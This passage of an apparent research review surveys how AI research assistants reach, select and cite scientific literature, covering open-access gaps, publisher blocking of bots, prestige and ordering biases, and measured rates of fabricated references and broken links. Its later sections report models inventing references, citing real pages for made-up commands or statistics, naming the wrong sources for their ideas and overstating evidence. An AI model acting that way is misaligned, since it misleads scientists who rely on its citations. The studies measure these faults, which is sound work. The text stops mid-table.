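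Publishers have since limited the abstracts available in open indexes. In November 2022 OpenAlex removed the abstracts of Springer Nature articles that were not open access, and in November 2024 it appeared to do the same for Elsevier. Kramer expected the second removal to affect about 1.1 million abstracts of recent articles and up to 11.5 million from all years. OpenAlex had held abstracts for 82% of Elsevier's recent articles. By September 2025 the figure was as low as 22.5%, according to a summary by Library Learning Space (2025) of a post by the librarian Aaron Tay. Crossref can't fill the gap, because Elsevier, Taylor & Francis, IEEE and the American Chemical Society deposited no abstracts there in 2023 or 2024.

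Kramer links the removals to the commercial value of abstracts. Elsevier had announced its own AI tool that makes heavy use of abstracts, and had sold another developer the right to use and display abstracts from its journals.

An embedding search can miss a paper entirely if the index lacks its abstract. *Tracing the Flow of Knowledge From Science to Technology Using Deep Learning* (2025) describes a system that needs an English abstract to represent a document. In the May 2024 version of OpenAlex, 45.5% of works had none, so the system left them out of its comparisons. Other systems embed the title alone, which keeps the paper searchable but gives the search little to match. An assistant can often get a missing biomedical abstract from PubMed, so the withdrawal of abstracts probably does more harm in fields such as engineering, which lack a free index of that size.

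Some gaps come from the indexes themselves rather than from publishers. OpenAlex's *Q2 2026 Town Hall* (2026) disclosed that the index had collected about three million abstracts from web pages but never passed them to the interface that other programs query. The fault affected papers from 2024 to 2026. A novelty check that searched OpenAlex before the repair was therefore less likely to find recent work, which scientists are least likely to know already.

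### How much full text is open

The latest count confirms that about half of new papers are free to read. The *OA Dashboard* from STM, a trade association of academic publishers, counts 4.2 million articles, reviews and conference papers in 2025. Publishers made the final version of 44% of them free on publication, which is known as gold open access. Another 6% were free in some other way, for example as a manuscript in a university repository.

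The share is lower for older work. In 2014, only 14% of papers were gold open access and 70% were available only by subscription, according to STM's *Total View*. By 2024, the figures were 40% and 54%. A claim that nobody has ever tested something covers papers from every year, so the current figure of 50% overstates an assistant's access to the relevant literature.

Fields differ less than they used to in how much of their literature is open access. In 2025, the gold open access share was one percentage point higher in the social sciences and humanities than in science, technology and medicine, according to STM's *Open Access Uptake by Discipline*. Elsevier's *Open access insights on disciplinary and global growth* put the open access share for 2023 at 43% in medicine and 39% in the life sciences.

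A program also needs a version of the paper it can process. *EMBL AI Librarian* (2026) describes a life-sciences search system that gets its papers from Europe PMC, a free archive. Its developers wanted to test it on 199 questions, each based on one paper. Europe PMC marked the papers behind 141 of the questions as having full text, but the system could fetch only 91 in the format it needed. The developers left out the other questions, so the test shows how well the system searches papers it can reach, not how often a paper is out of reach.

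A search of abstracts for earlier uses of a method could easily miss papers that used it without making it their main subject. *When AI Meets Science* (2026) looked for AI methods in the full text and the abstracts of about 348,000 papers. Among papers published up to 2019, signs of such methods appeared in 5.6% of full texts and 1.1% of abstracts. The researchers doubt that AI use in general was as high as the full-text analysis suggests, so the true gap may be smaller.

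### Blocked programs and licensed access

Some papers are free to read, but the websites that host them block some software. The American Meteorological Society makes its articles free after a year, and 11 of these free articles were among the 102 papers in the Spanish plume test. Without a library login, Anthropic's Claude Code found none of the 11 because the society's website blocked its automated requests. The site allowed requests from OpenAI's Codex, which found eight. A scientist comparing the two assistants might have attributed the difference to their models rather than to the website's blocking.

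Publishers have practical reasons to block bots. According to a talk summarised by PubTech Radar, bots made 5.7 billion requests to the medical publisher BMJ's websites in the first 16 days of April 2026, a period when BMJ would normally expect 19.7 million requests of all kinds. Nobody seems to have counted how many scholarly publishers block AI crawlers. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 that spread misinformation and found that the reputable sites blocked AI crawlers more. If the same is true of journals, blocking would leave assistants with fewer papers and a worse selection of them.

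Publishers also sell access. The deals that Ithaka S+R's *Generative AI Licensing Agreement Tracker* began to catalogue in 2024 were for training data, which does not let an assistant look up a particular paper later. Several arrangements from autumn 2026 do allow this:

- Six publishers, including Sage, the BMJ Group and China's Wanfang Data, agreed to share more than 20 million papers with Redpine, a Swedish company that supplies AI firms with non-public data. Redpine pays the publishers and authors for each use, according to Times Higher Education's *Publishers to share 20 million research papers with AI start-up* (2026).
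- Oxford University Press' *New pilot launched to connect trusted scholarship with AI-powered research* (2026) announced a trial that connects universities' AI tools to its content through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking AI models to outside tools and data.
- Silverchair (2026), which hosts journals for other publishers, started a shared connection of the same type for independent publishers.
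- Elsevier expanded LeapSpace, its own research assistant, to more than 23 million full-text articles and books. By the company's count in *Elsevier LeapSpace Sets a New Standard for Research-Grade AI*, this includes 42% of all research articles published since 2021.

Even Elsevier's collection lacks the full text of more than half of recent articles. Licensing also gives different products different parts of the literature, so two assistants with paid access may not be able to retrieve the same papers.

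An assistant may also fail to use the access it has. In *Who Decides What the AI Sees?*, Tay (2026) describes connecting a model to several search tools, including one for Wiley's journals and one for a library catalogue. Given the same prompt several times, the model sometimes used the search tool scite, sometimes Consensus and sometimes both. It never used the library catalogue, even when that was the most sensible choice. The trial was informal, but it suggests that a university could pay for a connection that its researchers' assistants don't use.

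### Patents, theses and other languages

OpenAlex does not include patents. This is a serious gap for a proposal about a drug, because a company may disclose a compound and its effects in a patent long before it publishes a paper, and may never publish one. A standard OpenAlex search also leaves out 192 million records from data archives and university repositories, which hold many theses. OpenAlex puts these records in a separate expansion because their quality is lower.

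Indexes can also omit an article's references to reports and books. Borrego and Urbano found that the OpenAlex record for one article listed only five of its nine references, leaving out three documents from the US Department of Education and a book. Some conferences do not register DOIs for their papers, which makes it harder for an index to identify a paper and match it with its preprint.

The same problem affects Chinese journals. *Beyond openness* (2025) sampled their articles in OpenAlex and found that very few records had a DOI. A likely reason is that China's DOI agencies offer no standard open data service like Crossref's. OpenAlex covers languages more evenly than Web of Science does, but it labels some papers in other languages as English. A search filtered by language can therefore miss relevant papers, and a count of English papers will be too high.

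Supplementary tables are even harder to search. An article on a drug screen may discuss only five of the thousands of compounds tested and list the rest in a spreadsheet that the abstract doesn't mention. If KIRA6 appears only in that spreadsheet, a search of titles and abstracts will not find the test, even though it is public.

### Results that nobody published

Many experiments never become papers, so they can't be indexed. *Publication bias in the social sciences*, a 2014 paper by Annie Franco, Neil Malhotra and Gabor Simonovits, examined 221 survey experiments from an American programme that kept a record of every study it ran, including unpublished ones. Researchers were 40 percentage points more likely to publish a strong result than a null one, and 60 points more likely to write it up. Many null results were therefore lost before a journal could reject them.

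Medicine has better records because drug companies must report trials to regulators. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared journal articles with the US Food and Drug Administration's files on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants. The agency judged 38 trials positive, and all but one of those were published. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were unpublished, 11 were published as if they had succeeded, and only three were published as failures or doubtful results. As a result, 94% of the published trials appeared successful, while the agency judged 51% of all 74 trials positive.

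An assistant with access to every journal article on those drugs would have made the same mistake, and checking its citations would not have caught it. The assistant would have needed the regulator's files to correct the error.

Trial registers can show that somebody tried a treatment even if no paper followed, but they are incomplete too. US law requires the sponsors of many trials to post results on the register ClinicalTrials.gov, normally within a year of completion. In 2020 Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre checked 4,209 trials that were due to report and found that 41% had posted results on time and 64% had posted them at all. Laboratory tests on cells, like the one on KIRA6, have no comparable compulsory register.

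### Does wider access improve an assistant's answers?

Wider access helps an assistant find papers. In the Spanish plume test, researchers ran Codex (GPT-5.6 Sol) and Claude Code (Claude Opus 5) in summer 2026. They gave each assistant the same prompt twice, first without a library login and then with the University of Manchester's subscriptions. Codex found 42 of the 102 articles without the login and 82 with it. Claude Code found 15 without it and 79 with it. Each assistant ran only once in each condition, so chance may explain some of the change, but it is unlikely to explain most of it.

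The test did not show whether the extra papers led to better answers, because the researchers gave every AI tool all 102 articles when they later asked for a synthesis of the literature. *Affinage* (2026), which presents a system that summarises what genes do, comes closer to an answer by comparing summaries based on abstracts with summaries based on full text. For 76 genes, full text yielded 1,075 findings and abstracts 925, a gain of 16.2% that required about 15 times as much reading. But an AI judge preferred the full-text summary in 20 comparisons and the abstract-based one in 24, and called 33 a tie. Abstracts may be enough for a general account of a gene. The result is weak evidence about novelty claims, because a single detail in one paper can determine whether an idea is new.

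Access may also influence which papers a model can cite from its training. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) examined references from ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Of the real references, 77% to 92% were open access, compared with roughly 50–55% of the literature. These papers were also heavily cited, with median citation counts of 359 to 1,132, compared with 50 to 100 for their fields. Heavily cited papers may be more likely to have a free copy, which could explain part of the high share of open-access papers.

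No study seems to have given one assistant narrow and then wide access to the literature and asked experts to compare the resulting proposals. Without such a study, an audit of an index shows which papers an assistant could have missed, but not whether missing them made a particular proposal worse. The missing papers may be marginal. In the Spanish plume test, five tools in their initial searches together named only 57 of the 102 articles, but these included three of the four specifically about the subject. The fourth was a 1998 article in *Weather*, whose older issues are online only as scanned images.

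## Experiments on which papers an assistant selects and uses

An assistant can have every relevant paper in its index and still open only a few, stop searching too early, or base its whole proposal on one paper. Researchers can study these choices separately from access to papers by keeping the available papers the same and changing how the assistant selects among them.

### Choosing from a fixed list

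In *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations*, Chupilkin (2026) showed copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol the titles and abstracts of all 114 regular articles in the 2025 issues of the *American Economic Review*. Each copy said which articles it would read in full. Five hundred copies chose independently, from shuffled lists, and picked about 17 articles each. One article appeared in all 500 selections, and 24 appeared in none.

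Groups of 100 copies covered between 68 and 79 articles, and all 500 together covered only 90. The copies had no research question, so the 24 articles may just have been of narrow interest. A specific question would probably have produced different lists.

Another 500 copies could see how many earlier copies in their group had chosen each article. Each picked about 14 articles, and together they picked 73 different ones. Chupilkin then added five false selections to the counts of some randomly chosen articles. Later copies picked these articles 60% of the time, compared with 14% for the same articles without the false selections. If one agent in a system such as Co-Scientist happens to pick a paper early, the others may treat it as important for that reason alone.

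### Prestige and citation counts

A paper's journal, authors and citation count can also influence whether a model picks it. Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026), in *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, gave eight models 250 computer science questions, each with ten candidate papers, and asked for the best paper. They then swapped the journal, authors and citation count between prominent and obscure papers without changing the titles or abstracts. The models changed their pick in 39.2% of cases. The rate was 22–27% for GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a preview of Gemini 3 Flash, and 63% for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model.

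Some of those changes may be due to chance, because the models ran with default settings and can answer the same prompt differently each time. But chance does not easily explain the shift in the totals. The prominent papers made up 30% of the candidates and received 52.1% of the recommendations with their real details, but 32.5% after the swap. If the models had judged only titles and abstracts, that share would have stayed near 52%. Inflating the details of mid-ranking papers had a much smaller effect, raising their share from 20.8% to 22.8%.

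In a pilot with three small models, the venue (journal or conference) affected the models' picks most, citation counts affected them less, and the authors' institutions hardly affected them at all. A strong instruction to ignore prestige cut the rate of changed picks from 44.2% to 31.4%, but it cut mentions of prestige in the models' explanations much more, from 31.6% to 7.6%. An explanation that doesn't mention prestige is therefore weak evidence that prestige didn't affect the pick.

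The preference for well-known papers is clearer when models cite from memory. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, removed citation sentences from 1,746 conference papers on language processing and asked six models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, to fill the gaps. The papers the models chose had 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as those the human authors chose. The models' training dates may explain part of the difference, since papers too new for them to recall also have few citations.

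The human authors relied most on recent, less-cited work when they disagreed with a paper or claimed to improve on it. About 19% of their citations were of this kind, compared with 11–17% of the models'. An assistant that makes fewer such citations, as these models did, could leave out the recent result that casts doubt on its hypothesis.

*SurveyAgent-HKA* (2026) reports that AutoSurvey and SurveyX, two search-based systems for writing literature surveys, retrieved more recent preprints with few citations because they selected papers by similarity. Human reference lists are not a neutral standard for judging such systems. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026) found that people cited their direct collaborators 2.5 times as often as the strongest automated rankers selected those collaborators' papers. An AI judge rated only 51% of the human citations as at least moderately relevant,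 compared with 86–88% of those rankers' selections.

### How early finds steer a search

An assistant that searches in rounds reads a few papers, uses them to write its next query, and decides whether to continue. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this can produce a one-sided report even when every citation is accurate. If an early paper supports the hypothesis, the assistant may write queries that resemble that paper, open more supporting papers, and stop before it reaches the evidence against the hypothesis.

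The experiment used 200 questions from MS2, a dataset built from medical systematic reviews, which try to gather all the studies on a question. The questions came with 3,169 candidate studies. Each study had a score from −1 to 1, equal to the probability that it reported a significant increase in the outcome minus the probability that it reported a significant decrease. The experiment treated the average score of all the candidates for a question as the right answer, and the average score of the studies an agent had read as the agent's conclusion.

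Two open models, Qwen2.5-32B and OLMo3-7B, searched for four rounds. The search tool ranked supporting studies first in some runs and opposing studies first in others. The ranking order changed the average of what the agents read by 0.24, although the candidate studies were the same.

Xiao and colleagues also tested a public agent, Open Deep Research, on 36 debatable claims, using Qwen2.5-32B as its model. Each pair of runs began with the same query but had opposite rankings. By the fourth round, 64% of the pairs had different queries and 75% had opened different sequences of documents. After two searches, the documents the agent had read pointed in the wrong overall direction (positive, negative or neutral) in 49% of runs. The rankings were deliberately extreme, so the results show the effect a biased ranking can have but do not measure how biased ordinary searches are.

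In a further 4,800 runs, Xiao and colleagues tested the agent's choice of papers separately from its decision to stop searching. They replaced the agent's choices with random ones, its stopping decision with a fixed ten rounds, or both. Agents that decided for themselves when to stop did so after about five rounds. Across three repeats, the effect of the agent's choices on a given question was fairly repeatable (a correlation of about 0.68), but the effect of its stopping decision was not (about 0.10). The experiment does not show that stopping early consistently pushed the conclusion on a question in one direction.

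Their proposed correction, called CESS, first predicts the score of every candidate, including those the agent never opens. When the agent reads a paper, CESS calculates the error between the paper's score and the prediction. It gives the error more weight if the agent was unlikely to choose that paper or to search for that long. With ten candidates, an error on a paper that had a 40% chance of selection gets a weight of 1/(10 × 0.4), or 0.25, compared with 2 for a paper that had a 5% chance. CESS uses the weighted errors to adjust the average prediction, but applies only part of the adjustment because a few papers can make the full adjustment unstable.

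On MS2, CESS reduced the average error by 9.2% and the effect of ranking by 39.4%. With the public agent, it reduced the error by 60.1%, from 0.573 to 0.229. Most of that reduction came from the initial predictions, which had an error of 0.240 before the agent read anything. CESS also needs a full list of candidates and the probability of every choice the agent made, and a scientist who uses a commercial assistant on the open web has neither.

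### What unreachable papers could change

If the agent had no chance of selecting some of the papers, no weighting can correct for them, and CESS gives an interval instead of a single number. Let ρ be the share of papers out of reach and A the average score of the rest. On a scale from −1 to 1,

(1 − ρ)A − ρ ≤ full average ≤ (1 − ρ)A + ρ.

Suppose that 30% of the papers are inaccessible and the rest report an average result of 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1. The accessible papers contribute 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 to the full average, and the inaccessible ones could add or subtract up to 0.30. The full average therefore lies between −0.02 and 0.58, so it could be positive or negative. It would be −0.02 only if every inaccessible paper reported the strongest possible opposite result, which is unlikely, but the accessible papers don't rule it out.

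The average is certain to be positive only if A exceeds ρ/(1 − ρ), which is about 0.43 in this example. In some fields, paywalls may put half the papers out of reach. The threshold is then 1, the top of the scale, so even reading every accessible paper could not establish the sign of the average without an assumption about the rest.

The interval is reliable but can be too wide to be useful. In one simulation, it contained the right answer in all 16,000 cases. However, the agent could reach only 3.6% of the documents on average, so a typical interval was about 1.93 units wide on a 2-unit scale. The formula also applies only to averages, not to claims that something is absent.

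### Do repeated runs return the same sources?

Pykälä and Kaski (2026), in *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, sent the same cybersecurity question to Google's Deep Research ten times on 27 April 2026. The median report cited 79 web addresses. They compared pairs of reports by Jaccard similarity, the number of addresses in both reports divided by the number in either. The median was just over 0.01, so two lists of 79 would share only one or two addresses. The names in the reports, such as those of organisations and products, overlapped more, with a median similarity of 0.12. The tenth report still added new names of most kinds.

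Chupilkin's copies made much more consistent selections, but they chose from 114 abstracts rather than the open web. Many web pages contain the same information, and two addresses can lead to the same source, so the low figure overstates how much the evidence changed. Results from a single cybersecurity prompt also can't establish how stable an assistant's citations to scientific papers are. Together, the two experiments suggest that repeating a search can recover papers missed by chance but not papers the model never selects.

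### From eight papers to an idea

The papers an assistant selects also affect the range of ideas it proposes. Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*, measured this with 24,836 papers from January to July 2026 on 15 machine-learning topics. They used five strategies to choose papers, and each produced ten sets of eight papers for every topic:

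- Semantic search drew eight papers at random from the 100 whose embeddings were closest to the topic's.
- Citation ranking drew eight from the 100 most-cited papers among those relevant to the topic.
- Combined search started with close matches, added papers that shared methods, datasets or other entities with them, and then added papers that other work often cited alongside these.
- Reference expansion took one core paper and up to seven of its references, filling any gaps with semantic search.
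- Chain of ideas started from two papers and followed citations backwards and forwards in time to build two short lines of related work.

Ten open models, with 27 to 35 billion parameters, read the titles and abstracts and wrote five ideas from each set. As a baseline, they also wrote ideas from the topic alone. This produced 45,000 ideas. Wang and colleagues measured variety as the average distance between the ideas' embeddings, and based their main comparison on four models from 2025.

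Ideas generated from the same eight papers were 5.6–17.9% less varied than ideas generated from the topic alone, whichever strategy had chosen the papers. When the researchers pooled ideas from all ten sets of papers, four of the strategies gave 10.2–18.1% more variety than the baseline. The exception, chain of ideas, gave 0.8% less, and its ten sets were also the most alike. A scientist who wants a wider range of ideas is therefore likely to do better by changing the papers than by asking again with the same ones.

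Retrieval's advantage over using no literature may be shrinking. In the 2026 versions of the same four model families, ideas written without papers were more varied than before, and ideas written with retrieval were on average slightly less varied than this baseline. Three commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, also produced less varied ideas from a single set. Pooling sets raised their variety above the baseline under semantic search, citation ranking and reference expansion, but not under combined search.

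Retrieval had little effect on average quality. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the ideas generated from the topic alone an average score of 5.83 out of 10, and the averages for the five strategies ranged from 5.72 to 5.91. Three doctoral students rated 20 of the ideas, and their quality ratings correlated with the model's at only 0.31, so such small differences are weak evidence of a real difference in quality. Embedding distance is also an imperfect measure, because two descriptions of the same method can be worded differently.

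### Which papers the model relies on

To find out which of the eight papers had shaped an idea, Wang and colleagues kept the finished text fixed and removed one paper at a time from the prompt. The model recalculated its probabilities for each next word fragment. If these changed a lot, the missing paper had probably influenced that part of the text. Wang and colleagues measured the change with Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. They averaged the divergence over each part of the idea (motivation, core idea, approach and validation plan), then converted each part's averages into shares that add up to 100% across the eight papers. The paper with the largest share "leads" that part.

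One or two papers between them led all four parts in 79.3% of ideas, and a single paper led all four in 39.5%. If each part's leading paper were drawn at random from the eight, one or two papers would lead all four parts only about 10% of the time. Two ideas from the same set had the same leading paper for a given part in 38.7–43.2% of cases, compared with 12.5% by chance. These figures come from five of the 15 topics.

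The other papers may still have been used. In one idea, the top paper had 36.73% of the influence and the second had 36.63%. When two papers overlap, removing one at a time also underestimates the influence of both, because the model can get the same information from the one that remains. As a check, the researchers compared the scores with human ratings of how closely each paper related to the idea. The correlation was 0.45, compared with 0.36 between the human raters.

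When the models named their sources after writing, they included the leading paper for only 78% of the parts. In one case, GLM-4 proposed a method based on "Indra representations", the subject of one of its eight papers. That paper had 83% of the influence on the approach, but the model named three others as its sources. A scientist who followed up only those three would have missed the earlier work closest to the idea.

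The order of the papers made a large difference. Even after the researchers shuffled the papers, the first one received 21.7–34.5% of the influence, depending on the model. No other position received more than 16.4%, and an equal share would be 12.5%. Part of this difference may come from the method, since removing the first paper shifts the position of all the others. If the effect is real, a search engine's ranking affects both which papers reach the model and how much the model relies on each.

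### How far ideas move from their starting papers

Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, looked beyond machine learning and studied 219,655 ideas in 12 fields. They combined five designs, including a version of Co-Scientist's tournament, with five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4. Each run began with five related papers, and four of the designs could search Semantic Scholar for more.

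The ideas had an average embedding distance of 0.322 from the centre of their five starting papers, compared with 0.410 for human papers that later cited at least one of the five. The distance was 0.265 for the design without search and ranged from 0.313 to 0.382 for those with search. Search therefore seems to help ideas move further from the starting papers, but they still stayed closer than the human papers did.

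The comparison may exaggerate how adventurous the human papers were, because a human paper counted even if it cited one of the five only in passing, whereas the agents received all five as their starting point. In a result that does not depend on this comparison, only 10.5% of the ideas had a research question absent from the starting papers, while 90.4% included a new method. A language model classified the ideas, but the difference is large.

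To find a link like Swanson's between fish oil and Raynaud's disease, an assistant has to search a literature that the starting papers don't cite. Few experiments test this. *Sparking Scientific Creativity via LLM-Driven Interdisciplinary Inspiration* (2026) compares ideas that bring a concept from one field into another. Its judging instructions favour ideas that are "surprising but still credible" and give no extra credit for being easier to apply. The scores measure how promising a combination looks, but not whether an assistant would choose the paper from the other field unprompted.

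The models that Liu and colleagues tested cited authors who were further from the citing authors in the co-authorship network than the authors humans cited, which is a small reason for optimism. But authors who are distant in that network may still work in the same discipline, and all the citing papers were about language processing. Wang and colleagues' method could test more directly whether models draw on other disciplines, if researchers put a few papers from another discipline among the eight and counted how often one of them was the main source of the core idea.

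## Measurements of fabricated references and unsupported claims

Citations in a proposal can have five kinds of error. The cited work may not exist, or its link may be dead or wrong. A real source may not contain the claim, or may support only a weaker version of it. The proposal may also accurately report a source that is unreliable or retracted. A program can look up a title in seconds, but an expert needs much longer to judge whether a source is reliable. Researchers have therefore measured invented references far more thoroughly than unreliable sources.

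### References to works that do not exist

In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2025) asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, for papers on a marketing technique called RFM analysis. The model produced a typical fabricated reference, "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making", with four authors, a journal and page numbers. No such paper exists. The model seems to have combined real author names, the opening of a real title and a real journal name, and made up the rest.

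Niimi then had the model name five papers on each of 20 computer-science topics, without search, and checked all 100 references by hand. Fifteen were completely correct, 68 cited real papers but had some wrong details, and 17 matched no known paper. Among the real papers, the model's accuracy rose with the logarithm of citation count (a correlation of 0.75). Niimi fitted an S-shaped curve with its midpoint at about 90 citations, where −2.360 + 0.523 × ln(citations) equals zero. For papers with about 1,250 or more citations, the model could reproduce references almost word for word.

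These thresholds come from one model and a small sample, and the upper one is just the citation count of the least-cited paper in the near-perfect group. The model got the title wrong even for a paper with 19,612 citations, which it called "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives", apparently by merging it with similar papers. Titles and first authors became reliable at lower citation counts than journals and co-authors did, while the accuracy of the year was unrelated to citation count. Models therefore recall obscure papers less accurately, in addition to selecting them less often.

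*Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models cite better after fine-tuning on scientific text, which means training an existing model further on a narrower body of material. The study used 18 models and 2,500 scientific concepts from five broad fields. Each model wrote a 200-word paragraph about a concept and then supplied references. The researchers looked up the references in Crossref and compared each fine-tuned model with the general model it came from.

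Their citation score is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of a model's references that exist, and quantity, which reaches its maximum at five real references. A model that gives eight references, four of them real, has a precision of 0.5 and a quantity of 4/5, or 0.8. Its score is 2 × 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 + 0.8), or about 0.62. The score fell after fine-tuning in every pair. For example, it fell from 0.373 for Qwen3-32B to 0.231 for its scientific version, and from 0.400 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.327 for OpenScholar's model.

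In the paragraphs themselves, the scientific models on average made fewer supported claims and used more assertive language, but the differences were small and varied between model families. The better of the two automatic fact-checkers agreed with human judgements on only 69% of claims, and the human annotators agreed with each other on 72%. Abu Ahmad and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned models were less reliable on every type of error, but their evidence is much stronger for references than for other facts. The scientific models were also fairly small, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the largest commercial systems.

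### Links that lead nowhere

Web search should make fabrication rarer, because a system can copy the address of a page it has found, but it can still give the reader a useless citation. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) found in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* that the open-source agent MS-Agent sometimes cited its own internal notes in a finished report, using markers such as "Note: 02e74b". These markers identified notes that the system's agents had shared with each other, but a reader could not open them.

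*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) measured broken links on a larger scale. The study examined two deep-research agents, from Google and OpenAI, which search the web in several steps and write long reports with citations. It also examined eight models with simpler web search. All ten systems were from 2024 or 2025. A program requested every link in their answers to 100 research questions and, if a link failed, looked for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. A failed link counted as stale if it had an archived copy, which meant that the page had once existed, and as hallucinated if it did not.

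Depending on the system, 5.4% to 18.5% of links failed and 3.0% to 13.3% counted as hallucinated. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest hallucination rate and Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research the highest. Rao and colleagues call these rates lower bounds, but the archive has gaps, and counting a dead link to a real page it never saved as hallucinated would make the rates too high.

The two deep-research agents together had a hallucination rate of 10.7%, compared with 4.8% for the eight simpler systems. Google's agent supplied nearly three-quarters of the agents' links, so this difference doesn't show that deeper research generally produces more false links. OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5%, and most of its broken links had once worked. Four of OpenAI's simpler systems had no stale links, so every broken link they gave counted as hallucinated. These systems may have written some addresses from memory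 instead of copying them from search results.

A second test used 168,021 links from three newer models, which answered expert-written questions in 32 fields. The share of broken links ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. Claude Sonnet 4.5 varied most between fields, from 4.0% in mathematics to 17.4% in healthcare and medicine. GPT-5.1 gave more links per question than Gemini 2.5 Pro (46.4 compared with 10.7), and a larger share of them were broken (8.5% compared with 4.2%).

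Automated correction worked well. Rao and colleagues gave the three models a link-checking tool called urlhealth and let them replace bad links before finishing their answers to 435 of the questions. By the tool's own classification, the share of broken links changed as follows:

| Model | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% |
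| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% |

The tool could not classify another 10–20% of links, often because a website blocked it. When the researchers opened 600 unclassified links in a real browser, 11% were dead. If that share held for GPT-5.1, about 2% of all its links would be dead but undetected. The model also has to act on the tool's warnings. In an early trial, the smaller GPT-5 nano kept proposing links that the tool had flagged, and 48 hallucinated links remained after as many as 14 rounds of correction. The tool cannot check whether a working page supports the claim.

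### Real sources that do not support the claim

In one of Hirsch and colleagues' examples, an agent in Nvidia's AI-Q system gave detailed commands for scheduling changes in the size of a computing cluster on Google's cloud service. It cited a real page of Google's official documentation, but it had invented the commands. A second agent then condensed the procedure into a vaguer recommendation for the final report and kept the citation. A check of that second step alone would have found nothing wrong, because the agent had summarised its input faithfully.

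Older models often made claims that their cited sources did not support. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* cites a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues, who asked seven models medical questions. Between 50% and 90% of the answers were not fully supported by the sources they cited. Even when GPT-4o could search the web, about 30% of its individual statements were not supported by its sources.

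More recent models still cite papers that do not support their claims. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) put unsolved biomedical questions to three models, a task close to proposing hypotheses. Nearly all the works they cited existed, apart from some clinical-trial numbers that GLM-5.1 invented. Two AI judges, GLM-5.1 itself and Claude Opus 4.7, then compared each claim with the cited paper's title and abstract. They found no support for 13.1% and 7.6%, respectively, of DeepSeek-V4's citations, 20.2% and 13.0% of Qwen3.6's, and 56.7% and 64.9% of GLM-5.1's, though the GLM-5.1 figures come from only 97 citations. Many of the remaining citations supported only part of the claim. GLM-5.1 judged that 41.2% of DeepSeek-V4's citations gave full support. Because the judges did not read the full papers, they may have rejected some citations that a results section or table would have justified.

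*Cited but Not Verified* (2026) found a similar problem in deep-research agents. Even when a link worked and led to a relevant page, the page often did not support the claim it was cited for. One cause may be how models attach citations. Van Dort and Heuss (2026) studied a model that used retrieved passages and found that its decision to add a citation was separable from whether the cited passage was the source of the statement.

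Hirsch and colleagues wanted to know which agent in a system introduces such errors. They studied AI-Q, MS-Agent and a third open-source system, TrajectoryKit, on 20 research questions. For each unsupported sentence in a final report, an AI judge worked backwards through the agents:

1. It looked for support in the material the agent had received. If that material did not fully support the sentence, the error was a hallucination.
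2. If there was support, it checked whether the supporting text had citations of its own.
3. It then checked whether the agent had carried those citations over to its own sentence.
4. If the agent passed all these checks, the judge repeated them on the agent that had supplied the supporting text.

Citations supported 58.7% of the sentences that needed them in AI-Q's reports, 28.5% in MS-Agent's and 7.1% in TrajectoryKit's. Some of the unsupported sentences were still true. About 70% of the errors in AI-Q's reports were citation faults, such as a correct sentence about Berkshire Hathaway that had lost its reference to the company's 1992 shareholder letter. In TrajectoryKit's reports, 95% of the errors were hallucinations, and the agent that wrote the report often cited sources for statistics it had made up. TrajectoryKit ran entirely on gpt-oss-20b, a small model, which probably explains much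 of the difference, but the study did not test the systems with the same models.

The orchestrator, which coordinates the other agents and assembles the report, introduced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's reports. Errors appeared in 3.8% of the snippets AI-Q took from single pages, but in 62.0% of the sampled sentences in its summaries of several pages. This is worrying for hypothesis generation, which depends on combining papers. On 50 questions, giving the orchestrator snippets instead of other agents' notes raised the share of supported sentences from 64.5% to 69.7%. A one-line instruction to use only cited information raised it to 69.6%. Each average had a standard error of three to four percentage points, so chance could explain part of these gains.

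The AI judge chose the same label as human annotators for 76% of the 50 sentences checked. In this study, a "hallucination" is information the agent had not received, so it can still be true. In one case, the cited web page included some of the unsupported points, which the model may have learned in training.

### Claims stated more strongly than their sources

A sentence can overstate the evidence even when its citation supports part of it. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, call this "smoothing". In one of their examples, a report discussed a way for institutions to train a shared model without pooling their data. It said the method "fundamentally resolves" the problem of differences between the institutions' data and strictly preserves privacy. According to the evidence, the method reduces the problem, but performance still falls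 as the datasets diverge, and privacy attacks remain possible.

Singha Roy and colleagues tested seven systems on questions from four benchmarks. They extracted the main conclusions from each report and had one AI agent search the cited documents for support and another search them for exceptions and contrary results. A judge model compared each conclusion with this evidence and scored it from 1, for no overstatement, to 5. A score of 3 or more meant that the overstatement was material. On ResearcherBench, the largest of the four sets, the share of conclusions with such a score was:

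| System | Materially overstated |
|---|---|
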